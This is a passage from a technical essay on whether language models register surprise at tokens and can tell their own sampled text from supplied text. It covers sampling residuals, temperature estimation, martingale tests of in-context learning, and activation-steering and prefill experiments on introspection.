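The brackets in the third column explain the results. The first method subtracts 0, the starting model's prediction after 0.8, while the other two subtract 0.32, the network's actual prediction. Whether a self-generated token counts as an error therefore depends on which prediction it is compared with. A token of 0 would produce no change under the first method, but the network never predicted 0 for that position after seeing the first pair. Supplying 0 would lower the ridge fit to 0.303 and leave the first method at 0.4.

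As the identity argument implies, every coefficient in the table would be the same if a user had typed the 0.32.

Deeper networks may behave more like the ridge fit. Suppose a network took several gradient steps from 0 on the penalised loss after receiving its own prediction of 0.32. The coefficient would be 0.528 after the first step, then 0.359, 0.413 and 0.396, and would settle at 0.4. Trained transformers don't use plain repeated steps, but the algorithm in Proposition 2 also approaches the exact fit as layers are added. von Oswald and colleagues found that a six-layer linear network came close to an exact solver without matching it. Such a network would still respond to its own predictions as though they were slightly wrong, which would be a side effect of incomplete fitting.

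The example also suggests that a search for error comparisons could miss one. The usual formula for the ridge fit uses two running sums and a division, and never subtracts a prediction from a token. Yet its result changes with the mismatch between the token and the latest prediction, exactly as if it had subtracted one from the other. A network could work this way without containing any component that an experimenter would recognise as an error signal.

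The language-model experiments don't show which prediction those models use. In the test with pairs of sentences, the sentence that might surprise the model came first, before any context could change its expectations, so the starting and current predictions were the same. The game is more informative because the temporal-difference error uses an estimate that the learning algorithm keeps updating. A feature that tracks this error suggests that the model compares against something like the current estimate. But the error concerns the value of a move, and a correlation of 0.58 leaves much of the variation unexplained.

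The arithmetic leaves out sampling, an important feature of real language models. In the arithmetic, the network's output was its prediction, so the ridge fit could receive a target that matched its prediction exactly. A language model's sampler picks one token from a probability distribution, so even "all", the most likely word in the earlier example, leaves a gap of .56. Almost every self-generated token will therefore differ from even the current prediction, although these mismatches may cancel out over many random samples.

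## How surprising can a model's own samples be to it?

A model's own tokens can be just as surprising to it as anyone else's. If the sampler picks "that" in the earlier example, the token's surprise is 2.5 nats, the same as if a user had typed it. But at a sampling temperature of 1, the mismatches between predictions and sampled tokens average to zero.

### Mismatches that cancel

A single mismatch can be written as a residual, a list with one number for each token in the vocabulary. The list has 1 for the token that came and 0 for all the others, minus the predicted probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C, and the prediction is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If C comes next, the residual is

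(0, 0, 1) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9).

The residual is also the gradient of the observed token's log-probability with respect to the logits, which are the scores that go into the softmax. If z stands for the logits and k for the observed token,

log pₖ = zₖ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A small increase in logit i raises the first term only if i is the observed token, and raises the second term at a rate of pᵢ. The derivative, which is the residual, is therefore 1 − pᵢ for the observed token and −pᵢ for every other token. Training used the same numbers with the signs reversed in the example with "all".

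At a temperature of 1, the sampler picks token i with probability pᵢ. The residual's entry for that token is then 1 − pᵢ with probability pᵢ, and −pᵢ the rest of the time, so

mean residual = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − (1 − pᵢ)pᵢ = 0

mean surprise = Σ pₖ(−log pₖ) = entropy.

This is true of bad predictions as well as good ones, because the sampler uses whatever probabilities the network gives it. It also means if someone trained a model to predict its own temperature-1 samples, the gradient would average zero at first, and only random noise would move the weights.

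In the example, A has a surprise of 0.36 nats, B 1.61 and C 2.30, and the entropy of the prediction is 0.80 nats. The table shows the average surprise when the next token comes from different sources. In the supplied text, A and B each follow this context 20% of the time and C follows it 60% of the time.

| Source of the next token | Frequencies of A, B, C | Average surprise (nats) | Mean residual |
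|---|---|---|---|
| Own samples, temperature 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Own samples, temperature 0.5 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 | 0.49 | (0.21, −0.13, −0.08) |
| Own samples, temperature 2 | 0.52, 0.28, 0.20 | 1.09 | (−0.18, 0.08, 0.10) |
| Always the likeliest token | 1, 0, 0 | 0.36 | (0.3, −0.2, −0.1) |
| Supplied text | 0.20, 0.20, 0.60 | 1.77 | (−0.5, 0, 0.5) |

Every source produces mismatches on individual tokens, since the model didn't give any token a probability of 1. But at a temperature of 1, only supplied text can produce a systematic mismatch, meaning a nonzero mean residual. Here the supplied text contains C far more often than the model predicts and A far less often.

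The token frequencies in supplied text may happen to match the model's predictions, but average surprise alone can't confirm that they do. If A followed the context 77% of the time, C 23% and B never, the average surprise would again be 0.80 nats, equal to the entropy, even though the model's probabilities for all three tokens would be wrong. This is because the effects of the extra A's and C's on the average cancel out.

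The same context rarely occurs twice in real text, but the argument applies to each position separately, so the average surprise over a long passage must still be close to the average entropy. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) derives this for long texts that a model generates itself. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) adds that if another model wrote the text, the average surprise settles around the cross-entropy, which is the expected surprise when one model predicts tokens generated by another.

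The difference in average surprise becomes clear only over many tokens. In the example, the surprise of a single temperature-1 sample has a standard deviation of 0.70 nats, nearly as large as its mean of 0.80. Over 100 tokens with predictions like this one, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.07, which makes the gap between 0.80 and 1.77 clear. A single C is very weak evidence of where the text came from, because the sampler also produces C one time in ten. If a network does make error comparisons, it will find many errors in its own text, and only their long-run pattern can differ from the pattern in supplied text.

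### What other temperatures change

At any temperature other than 1, the sampler draws from different probabilities than the network produced. At 0.5, it picks A 91% of the time instead of 70%, so the model's own text is on average less surprising than its predictions imply. Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect. Greedy decoding is the extreme case of low temperature, where the sampler always picks the most likely token. That token's surprise cannot exceed the entropy, so the text never has positive excess surprise.

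Excluding unlikely tokens has a similar effect, even at temperature 1. If the sampler can choose only A or B, it picks them 78% and 22% of the time, and the average surprise falls to 0.64 nats. Many deployed models sample in one of these ways, so the exact cancellation is a special case.

The mean residual is zero at every temperature when measured against the adjusted probabilities, which could be considered the model's real prediction because they decide what it writes. But the network doesn't receive the temperature, so an error comparison inside it would have to use the unadjusted prediction or guess the adjustment from the text. There is some evidence that the difference between adjusted and unadjusted probabilities affects later predictions. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a base model's entropy stayed roughly flat during generation at temperature 1 but fell at low temperatures and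 rose at high ones.

### Could a model work out its own temperature?

In principle, a model could detect the temperature at which a text was sampled, because temperature leaves a statistical trace in the text. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026) estimates it from the logits at each position, by finding the temperature at which the observed tokens' logits add up to their expected total under the model. This is the temperature that makes the text most likely. It is above 1 exactly when the text's total surprise, calculated from the unadjusted predictions, is greater than the total entropy of those predictions.

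Mikhaylovskiy used language models to estimate the temperature at which a text was generated, testing them on 200-token texts from small and medium-sized models at temperatures from almost 0 to 2.4. A model's estimates for its own text were usually close to the true temperature. They failed near 0, where different settings produce the same text, and at high temperatures, for reasons Mikhaylovskiy could not explain. Some models consistently overestimated the temperature of other models' text. Mikhaylovskiy attributes this to the narrow predictions of fine-tuned models, and a very confident model does assign low probability to many of another model's choices.

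The method also works on human writing. With Qwen3 14B Base, the average temperature was 1.01 for poetry, 1.06 for Wikipedia text, 1.10 for jokes and 0.92 for Python code. So some supplied text is about as surprising to the model as its own samples would be on average. As with the text that never contained B, this doesn't prove that the model has the frequencies of individual tokens right.

The calculation needs the logits and a program to process them, so it doesn't show whether a model can do anything similar while it writes. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered low. At 1.5, it wrote "Relentless hordes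 stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered high.

Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal form of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report. They offered the exchanges as illustrations and noted that the model's answers were not always right.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, ran a larger test on two GPT and two Gemini models. They asked the models for factual, ordinary or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. On sentences from the two ends of the temperature range, their accuracy was no better than chance, and they judged their own sentences no better than other models did.

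These models seem to have judged by style, with no sign that they used how surprising the tokens were to them. One sentence is also much less evidence than Mikhaylovskiy's 200 tokens, so a model might do better with a longer passage. Song and colleagues argue that even a correct answer wouldn't be introspection if anyone else could get it just as easily from the same text. They compare this to someone waking up and reading their own temperature off a thermometer that an experimenter has used on them.

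### Forecasts after a model's own samples

The zero-mean residual concerns one prediction and the token drawn from it. It doesn't determine what the network predicts once that token is in its context. A stricter standard, from Bayesian statistics, covers those later predictions.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use the example of a medical trial with 100 patients, 50 of whom have reported results. A company asks a language model to generate the other 50 results one at a time, each based on the real results and those generated so far. The generated results add no information about the drug, so if the company repeats this many times, the model's average forecast for a new patient should be the same as its forecast before any results were generated.

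This is the martingale property. Write Z₁, Z₂ and so on for the results, n of which are real. The property requires that

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, ..., Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, ..., Zₙ)

for every outcome z and every k. The right-hand side averages over everything the model might generate in between. In words, given the same real data, the next result and the hundredth result from now should have the same forecast.

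The martingale property requires all future positions to have the same forecast, and it makes sense only when the order of the data doesn't matter, as with patients or coin tosses. Ordinary sentences don't satisfy it and shouldn't, since the word after "thanks" and the word after that have very different probabilities. A weaker rule holds for any model sampled at a temperature of 1, however bad its predictions are. The probability the model implies for one fixed future position, such as the tenth token from now, can't change on average as it generates the tokens in between.

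A coin shows how this works. Suppose a Bayesian predictor starts with no preference among the possible biases of a coin and then sees 32 tosses, 5 of them ones and 27 zeros. Its probability that the next toss is a one is (5 + 1) / (32 + 2) = 6/34, or .176. Now it samples a toss from this forecast and adds the result to its data:

- after a one, which has probability 6/34, the forecast rises to 7/35, or .200
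- after a zero, which has probability 28/34, it falls to 6/35, or .171

The forecast changes either way. The average of the two new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is 6/34, the same as before. This is the zero-mean residual again, because if x is the sampled toss, the change in the forecast is exactly

(x − 6/34) / 35.

The predictor thus corrects its forecast by a fraction of its latest error, as the ridge fit did in the earlier example. On its own samples these corrections average zero, so a model whose forecasts show no average drift may still be making error comparisons at every step.

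Temperature also matters here, because even a perfect Bayesian predictor drifts if the sampler doesn't draw from its forecasts. With greedy decoding, the predictor would write a zero every time, and after 34 of its own zeros the forecast would have halved to .088.

### No change on average, but change in every run

If the coin predictor keeps sampling, its forecast settles on a different value in each run, because the corrections get smaller as the data grow. One run may end near .12 and another near .25, with a standard deviation of about .06 across runs. The martingale property guarantees only that the average of these values is .176. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) makes the same point about simulated survey respondents, accepting that later respondents can legitimately differ from earlier ones if each one goes into the context before the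 model generates the next.

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, used this spread to measure what a transformer had inferred about a coin's bias. They trained a small transformer on sequences of ones and zeros, each with a randomly chosen bias, then gave it the 5 ones and 27 zeros and sampled many continuations. The fractions of ones in the completed sequences closely followed Beta(6, 28), the distribution Bayes' rule gives for the coin's unknown bias after those tosses.

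The differences between runs therefore show how uncertain the model was about the coin at the start, which a single forecast of .176 doesn't show. But they are information about the model, and someone who saw only the run that ended at .25 could easily mistake it for information about the coin. In a linear regression task, the values that Aswadi and colleagues recovered on unfamiliar prompts matched neither of their reference distributions. They don't know whether the network or the method caused the mismatch, or whether the method would work on large language models.

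### Do language models have the property?

Falck and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, on some tasks, GPT-4. The prompts contained coin tosses, draws from a bell curve, or short patient records that listed fever and a diagnosis. Each prompt stated that the data were independent draws from the same source. The models generated up to 200 continuations per setting.

Falck and colleagues compared the average of the first half of each continuation with that of the second half. They also tested whether a generated value was related as strongly to values much later as to those soon after it. They compared both results with the range that a true Bayesian predictor produced.

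With 50 real tosses and continuations of 25, most models stayed within the range, though GPT-4 often did not. Violations became common with continuations of 100. Every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed on the bell-curve data in the main setting, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 clearly failed on the patient records. When Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B continued 100 tosses with 1,000 of their own, their output drifted steadily towards ones. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from examples in the prompt is not Bayesian in these models.

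They also made sure the models couldn't tell the real data from their own output. GPT-4's chat format marks who wrote what, so they moved each value it generated into the user's part of the prompt before asking for the next. The model therefore received its own values as supplied text, and the drift came from how it updated its forecasts rather than from recognising its own output.

These models are now old, and later studies have found less extreme results. *Position* (2025) reports that the predictions of transformers trained specifically for Bayesian prediction narrowed slightly over the first few self-generated values and then stopped drifting.

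Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found a similar pattern in general-purpose models. They had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all earlier answers in context. In their main example, the average forecast drifted for about five answers, then levelled off. The drift shrank when they first put a few independently sampled answers in the prompt, or when they fine-tuned the models to make early forecasts match later ones.

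Kim and colleagues point out that levelling off doesn't establish the martingale property, because a stable average is necessary for it but not sufficient. The forecasts also didn't settle on better answers. On one set of commonsense questions, Llama's long runs gave 50% accuracy, compared with 78% when it answered directly, although the instruction to answer repeatedly may explain part of the loss. With five independent answers in the prompt, accuracy was again 78%.

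Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail such tests and ask how much the failures worsen prediction. After 256 supplied coin tosses, the log loss of two Qwen2.5 models was only 0.01 to 0.02 bits per toss higher than that of the exact Bayesian forecast. This is compatible with the drift that Falck and colleagues saw. Small errors can build up in a self-generated run because each toss is drawn from the model's own slightly wrong forecast, whereas supplied tosses come from the real coin and can correct it.

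A looser version of the test covers reasoning in ordinary language. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used a separate model to rate how strongly a language model believed a claim before and after it reasoned step by step or debated with a copy of itself. A Bayesian reasoner's change in belief shouldn't be predictable from its starting belief, but the models' changes usually were. On forecasting questions, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers, the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Random errors in the first rating are unlikely to explain this, because a rating that is too high by chance is likely to be followed by a lower one, which is the opposite pattern. Some tasks mix self-generated reasoning with outside evidence, and the test measures beliefs through another model's judgement, so it can't show whether the cause is how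 the network responds to individual tokens.

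## Do trained language models register surprise, and is it different for their own text?

At least one trained model, Llama-3.1-70B, seems to register surprise, both for its own text and for text it didn't write. The experiments by Asvin G. and Lindsey don't show how the network produces the internal states that track surprise. It might compare each token with the prediction it has just made, or it might compute separately how well the token fits the preceding words.

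### Lower entropy on a model's own answers

Llama's lower entropy on its own answers, mentioned earlier, came from a larger test. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five instruct models (language models further trained to act as assistants) answer 20 open-ended questions, such as "What causes seasons on Earth?", and then read each other's answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. One model writing especially predictable prose can't explain this, because such prose would lower the entropy of all five readers.

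The gap was near zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. An extra 0.1 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 10% more equally likely words, and an extra 0.4 nats to about 50% more.

The base model, which has only been pretrained, showed no such gap. Two later stages are enough to produce some of it: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to favour the better of two answers. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that DPO may also spread the effect beyond the assistant's turn in a chat. It surprised them that these stages were enough, because neither trains the model on text it is sampling at the time. They had explained the gap by saying that a model benefits from recognising its own output once that output has consequences for it, which would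 seem to require reinforcement learning or something like it. They leave open whether reinforcement learning produces a different kind of recognition.

A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to write in a certain style, so its predictions are more confident when it reads that style. A model trained mostly on legal contracts would have low entropy on contracts without recognising itself as their author. The exchange of answers can't separate the two explanations, because a model's own answers are also the best examples of its style.

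The abstract gives a much larger figure, with entropy 3 to 4 times lower on-policy than off-policy. That ratio compares a model writing its own chat answers with the same model reading text from elsewhere. It can't hold for every model size in the exchange of answers, because the gap there almost disappeared in the smallest models. When the text from elsewhere is a web page, it also differs from the chat answers in format, subject and style.

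Format and style can have large effects. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a model's effective number of options at each step, which is e raised to the average entropy. Alignment training, which includes the stages just described, usually cut this number by a factor of 2 to 5, lowering entropy by 0.7 to 1.6 nats. That drop is several times the gap between a model's own answers and those of other models. A short opening in the style of an aligned model also quickly narrowed a base model's predictions, even though that model hadn't had the training that is supposed to create self-recognition.

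*The Price of Format* (2025) treats the chat template, the set of markers around each turn, as itself a trigger for less varied output. Its experiments replace the real markers with meaningless ones or plain labels such as "User" and "Assistant". A similar experiment could separate the effects of format and source on the 3-to-4 ratio by putting web text in the assistant's turn and removing the markers from the model's own answers.

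### Is low surprise a sign of authorship?

A model's surprise alone can often identify it as the author of a text if the original prompt is in context. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026), four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters summarised BBC articles in one or two sentences. With the prompt in context, a model's average surprise was lower for its own summary than for a human one in 97% to 99.7% of pairs, depending on the model. Without the prompt, this was true of only 32% to 52% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The 32% came from Ministral-3-8B, whose surprise was usually lower for the human summaries, possibly because some were in its training data.

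The models' activations contained more information than this. Ardoin and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on activations from the middle of each network, and it separated the two kinds of summary almost perfectly, with or without the prompt. But humans wrote all the summaries used for comparison, so the classifier may have learned to detect AI writing in general. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), which tests a method that also uses internal states, suggests that the choice of comparison matters. With Qwen as the reader, the method attributed text correctly 99.5% of the time when the alternative author was human, but only 66% of the time when it was Llama.

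Low surprise is also not enough to make a model claim a text as its own. In a companion paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether it had written various short texts. The model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 that it had written its own summaries. For famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, the probability was near zero, even though the model had memorised them and its predictions had very low entropy. It was also about as likely to claim summaries written by a base model as summaries it had written itself.

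Entropy mattered more when Asvin G. had the model write as different characters. The default assistant usually claimed a librarian's summaries as its own and disowned a pirate's. Across 22 characters, it claimed fewer summaries the more its entropy on them exceeded the character's own (r = −0.81). When the model judged texts while playing a pirate or a dragon, a better predictor of whether it claimed a text was how far the character's entropy fell below the default assistant's on that text. Asvin G. interprets this as an implicit test of two hypotheses about who wrote the text, with the assistant as the standard alternative author. If so, the model compares two predictions of the same text rather than comparing a prediction with the token that followed. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model.

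### The surprise states

To look for surprise inside the network, Asvin G. and Lindsey ran the base model on web text, and the instruct model on both the same web text and its own chat answers. At each position they recorded the network's internal state and how surprising the latest token was under the prediction made one position earlier. They then sorted these states by surprise into 20 or 40 bins and averaged each bin, which produced the ordered curve at layer 21 described earlier.

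A curve of this kind is weak evidence by itself. All eight quantities tested gave ordered curves, including the entropy of the coming prediction, the surprise of the token before last and running averages, and many of these quantities rise and fall together in ordinary text. Researchers can also calculate quantities from a network's states that the network itself does not use. For example, *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) draws a straight line through the states at the last few words, extends it one step, and measures how far the next state lands from that point. Riccio and Maturo cite work in which deviations like this help predict how long people take to read a word, but the measure does not require the network to draw the line itself.

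A separate group, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), found related information in other models. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, they used a linear readout of the model's state at each token to estimate the average log-probability of the text up to that point. Across six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the readout explained 55% to 73% of the variation in that average, on sentences from different sources than those used to fit it. The average combines the surprise at every token so far, so it doesn't isolate the surprise at the latest one.

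Wang and colleagues also found that the states distinguish grammatical sentences from scrambled ones, and that this distinction is only moderately related to probability. The states therefore seem to carry partly separate information about how unlikely a word is and whether the sentence is malformed. Averages over very surprising tokens could easily include some of both.

### What one token does to the next prediction

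Asvin G. and Lindsey next tested whether surprise affects what the model predicts afterwards. They measured the entropy H of the model's prediction after a fixed context, appended one token, calculated its surprise S, and measured the entropy of the following prediction. They repeated this with tokens from 20 ranks, from the most likely to much less likely ones, to vary the surprise while keeping the earlier text the same. They used 20 chat prompts and 50 web passages with the instruct model, and 50 web passages with the base model.

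The results roughly followed a straight line:

change in entropy / H = a × (S − H) / H + β.

S − H is the excess surprise. The slope a measures how strongly the next entropy depends on it, and the intercept β is the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected (S = H).

The four-word example can illustrate the effects of a and β with invented values. The prediction after "So long and thanks for" has an entropy of 1.21 nats. If the slope is 0.1 and the intercept is zero, the surprising word "that" raises the entropy to 1.34 and the likely word "all" lowers it to 1.17. If the intercept is instead −0.3, the entropy falls after both words, but it is still higher after "that" (0.98) than after "all" (0.81).

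In the experiment, the slope was similar in all three conditions, so the network responded to excess surprise in much the same way in each. The intercept was near zero on web text, for both the base and the instruct model, but strongly negative in the chat format, so the chat format added a general fall in entropy. The chat measurements came from the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins, so part of this fall could be due to how quickly an answer becomes more predictable after its first word.

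At a temperature of 1, the excess surprise of a model's own tokens averages zero, as the previous section explained. The line then predicts that entropy will stay level on average when the intercept is zero, which is what Asvin G. and Lindsey saw when the base model continued web text. Text by another author can have positive excess surprise on average, which would raise entropy. This could explain part of the gap in the exchange of answers, even if the model doesn't identify the author.

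The line is also a problem for one of their suggestions about training. They propose that post-training makes the model more confident in chat, which leads to more low-surprise tokens, which make it still more confident. But a more confident model also has lower expected surprise, so its excess surprise still averages zero at a temperature of 1, and the sloped part of the line doesn't explain why confidence would build up. The feedback would need a lower temperature, or a response to surprise itself rather than excess surprise.

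Surprise can be related to later entropy without a surprise signal, as the coin predictor from the previous section shows. That program only updates two counts. When it gave a one a probability of .176, the entropy of its forecast was 0.466 nats. A one, the surprising result, raises the entropy to 0.500, and a zero lowers it to 0.458. On average the change is almost zero. This is the same pattern as on web text. In language, too, an unusual word often leads to less familiar text, where any good predictor would be less certain.

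### Steering the surprise states

The steering experiment addresses this objection by keeping the text fixed. Asvin G. and Lindsey took the average state for a given level of surprise, subtracted the overall average, and added half the difference to the network's states in layers 0 to 39. Steering towards low-surprise states lowered the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards high-surprise states raised it. The results held for states collected from the model's own chat answers and for states from the base model.

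Simple damage to the network is an unlikely explanation. Damage might well spread predictions out, but it wouldn't be expected to sharpen them when the push is reversed. The effect also doesn't occur for every direction related to uncertainty. Steering along the curve for the entropy of the coming prediction moved the actual entropy by no more than 0.06 nats, although the bins covered a range of 0.93 nats. That test used a stronger push over fewer layers, 4 to 20, so the two tests don't match exactly.

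The steering result shows that something in the surprise states affects the next prediction, but not that it is surprise. Surprising tokens tend to come with rare words, changes of topic and broken sentences, so adding the average difference also adds the effects of these. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) raises the further concern that a steering vector can produce the right behaviour without recreating a state the model naturally uses. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. Asvin G. and Lindsey also note that they ran some of their tests on only one model, that all their models were well behind the frontier, and that they didn't study agents, which switch constantly between their own text and tool outputs.

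### Different directions for own text and web text

The surprise states for the model's own answers lie in different directions from those for web text. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite. When the base and instruct models both read web text, the cosines between their directions were between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities. When the base model read web text and the instruct model produced its own chat answers, all eight cosines were between −0.06 and −0.38, ranging from nearly perpendicular to somewhat opposed.

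The shape of the curve was much more stable than its direction. On a similarity measure that ignores rotation, with a maximum of 1, six of the eight quantities, including the surprise of the latest token, scored at least 0.79 in the second comparison. Instruct models therefore seem to arrange levels of surprise in the same order in both settings, but in a different part of the space of possible states. A readout fitted to web text could completely miss surprise in the model's own answers.

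The model's own answers were in the chat format and the web text wasn't, so the rotation could be due to the format. The second set of directions therefore shouldn't be treated as a marker of self-generated text. A fair test would include another model's answers in the assistant's turn. By the identity argument, if a user pasted in one of the model's own answers with the same context and markers around it, the model would compute the same states as when it generated the answer, apart from rounding.

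The experiments found that the surprise states were still present and ordered when the model generated its own answers, and that pushing along them changed its predictions. This counts against the view that a model can register a mismatch only with supplied text, but it doesn't yet show that the network registers a mismatch with its own stored prediction.

### Comparison or fresh estimate?

The surprise states could reflect a comparison with a stored prediction, a fresh estimate, or, as mentioned earlier, mainly how rare a word is. The table shows what each explanation predicts for these states or, in the case of steering, for later entropy.

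| Experiment | Comparison with a stored prediction | Fresh estimate | Word rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the token and keep the context | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Steer the surprise states directly | Later entropy changes | Later entropy changes | Later entropy changes |
| Keep the token and change the context | Changes | Changes | No change |
| Keep every token and alter only the stored prediction | Changes | No change | No change |

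Asvin G. and Lindsey's one-token test and steering test correspond to the first two rows, where all three accounts make the same prediction. The test in the third row would rule out word rarity as the whole explanation. An experimenter could place "that" after a phrase where the model expects it and after one where it doesn't, then check whether the state at "that" moves along the surprise curve. Only the test in the fourth row distinguishes a stored comparison from a fresh estimate.

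For the fourth test, an experimenter could use two sentences that end in the same word. "That" is fairly surprising in "So long and thanks for that" but much more likely in "There is no excuse for that". The experimenter would copy the middle-layer state at "for" from the second sentence into the first, without changing any tokens. If the network compares "that" with a stored prediction, the state at "that" in the first sentence should then register less surprise. Asvin G. and Lindsey overwrote stored states in a different experiment, which concerned the topic the model had planned to write about and is covered in the next section.

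A simple swap would not settle the question, because the state at "for" contains both a prediction and information about the sentence it came from, and a fresh estimate might use that information. A better test would change only the part of the state that makes "that" more likely as the next word, and would check that the network could still recover the original sentence. As a control, the state at "for" could be changed only above layer 20. That change can't reach layer 21 at "that", so if it affected the surprise state there, something would be wrong with the experiment.

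Riccio and Maturo found words that were equally surprising at the top of the network but had reached that level at different depths. For the late ones, the middle layers still gave the actual word a low probability. Such words allow another test, which would show how developed the prediction behind the surprise states is. If the states at layer 21 depend on an early version of the prediction, the late words should register as more surprising than their final probabilities imply. A fresh estimate that used only a few layers might have the same bias, so this test couldn't distinguish it from a stored comparison.

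The closest existing experiment to the fourth row concerns a different kind of error. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) studied models as they wrote solutions to maths problems. At the end of each paragraph, they had the model finish the solution many times and counted how often it got the right answer. They defined the error as the change in this success rate from one paragraph to the next. Less than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough to predict it. In their examples, one such neuron's activity rose when the model found a key step and dropped when it made a logical mistake.

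The text in these experiments was the model's own, so a model can apparently represent that its writing has gone better or worse than expected. Xu and colleagues also found neurons that predicted success. When they silenced these neurons in early layers by setting them to zero, the neurons in later layers no longer predicted the error, while silencing random neurons had little effect. Silencing the top 1% of the success neurons in a single layer also cut one model's accuracy on maths problems from 75% to between 1% and 37%, depending on the layer. The error signal may therefore have disappeared because the model lost a stored expectation, or because its reasoning was disrupted more generally. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

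Their error also differs from surprise at a token, because a wrong step can have very low surprise, like the popular misconception in the first section.

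## Can a model check its output against what it was about to say?

To some extent, it can. If a developer writes an unlikely word into a chat model's turn and then asks about it, the model usually replies that the word was a mistake. If the developer also changes what the network has stored about the preceding text, the model may accept the word as its own. The relevant stored information is a cached intention, which is anything kept at earlier positions about what the model was about to say. This is broader than a next-token prediction because it can concern a single word or the topic of a whole answer.

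### A word the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and asked what word it brought to mind. Lindsey prefilled the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", then asked in the next user message, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically answered that it was an accident.

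Lindsey then repeated the test while adding a "bread" vector to the network's states at the sentence's tokens. To make the vector, Lindsey recorded the state just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average of such states for 100 other words. Because the vector came from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread, adding it to the earlier states might leave the same traces as a plan to say the word.

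With the vector in place, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to answer that it had meant to say "bread". It also made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one example, it then called its reason odd and took the claim back.

The full test used 50 random sentence-word pairs, with vectors of several strengths at layers throughout the network. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply disowned the word. The vector made Opus 4.1 disown the word less often only within a limited range of layers, and the effect was strongest slightly more than halfway through the network. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effects, and many of the other Claude models showed smaller ones.

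Two controls make the result more convincing. Lindsey added a vector for an unrelated word to test whether any disturbance would produce the effect, and the matching vector had a larger effect. Lindsey also added the matching vector after the prefilled word, at the tokens of the question about whether the word was an accident. This did not have a similar effect, although it should have if the vector simply made the model favour bread as a subject.

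As with the surprise states, the model could make a fresh estimate from the text or use what it had stored, and Lindsey considers both. The text was the same with and without the vector, so a fresh estimate from the words alone would have given the same answer in both cases. The model's answer must therefore depend partly on stored states.

Lindsey acknowledges that there are intermediate possibilities. The vector changes the network's stored representation of the sentence about the clock. The model could later use this altered representation to estimate which word the sentence would have suggested, without consulting a stored plan, and "bread" would then be a reasonable answer.

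The vector probably did change what the model would have said. In a companion experiment, Lindsey applied the vector to the sentence and let the models answer freely, and they often named the injected word or a related one. A model that accepts "bread" could therefore be right about what it would have said with the vector applied. But that experiment worked best with the vector about two-thirds of the way up the network, and a vector at that layer had no useful effect on whether the model accepted the prefilled word. If the check depended only on what the model would have said, the same layers should probably have worked in both experiments. The timing constraint described earlier may explain the difference. A change made two-thirds of the way up can reach only the top third of the layers at later positions, and the checking may happen in lower layers.

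Lindsey suggests that attention could make this comparison. If a query represented the word in the model's turn and a key represented the intended word, a strong match would mean that the two words agreed. The experiments don't identify any heads that do this.

This check can show whether a word fits what the model was likely to generate, but by the identity argument, even a perfect version couldn't detect who wrote the word. If the sampler had drawn "bread" after the sentence about the clock, the check would have classified the word as supplied text even though the model had generated it.

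### Plans for a whole answer

A model can also have an intention about the topic of its answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey studied this with eight pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt let the model choose the topic, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named it, as in "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". Other pairs were about sports, chemical elements and philosophers.

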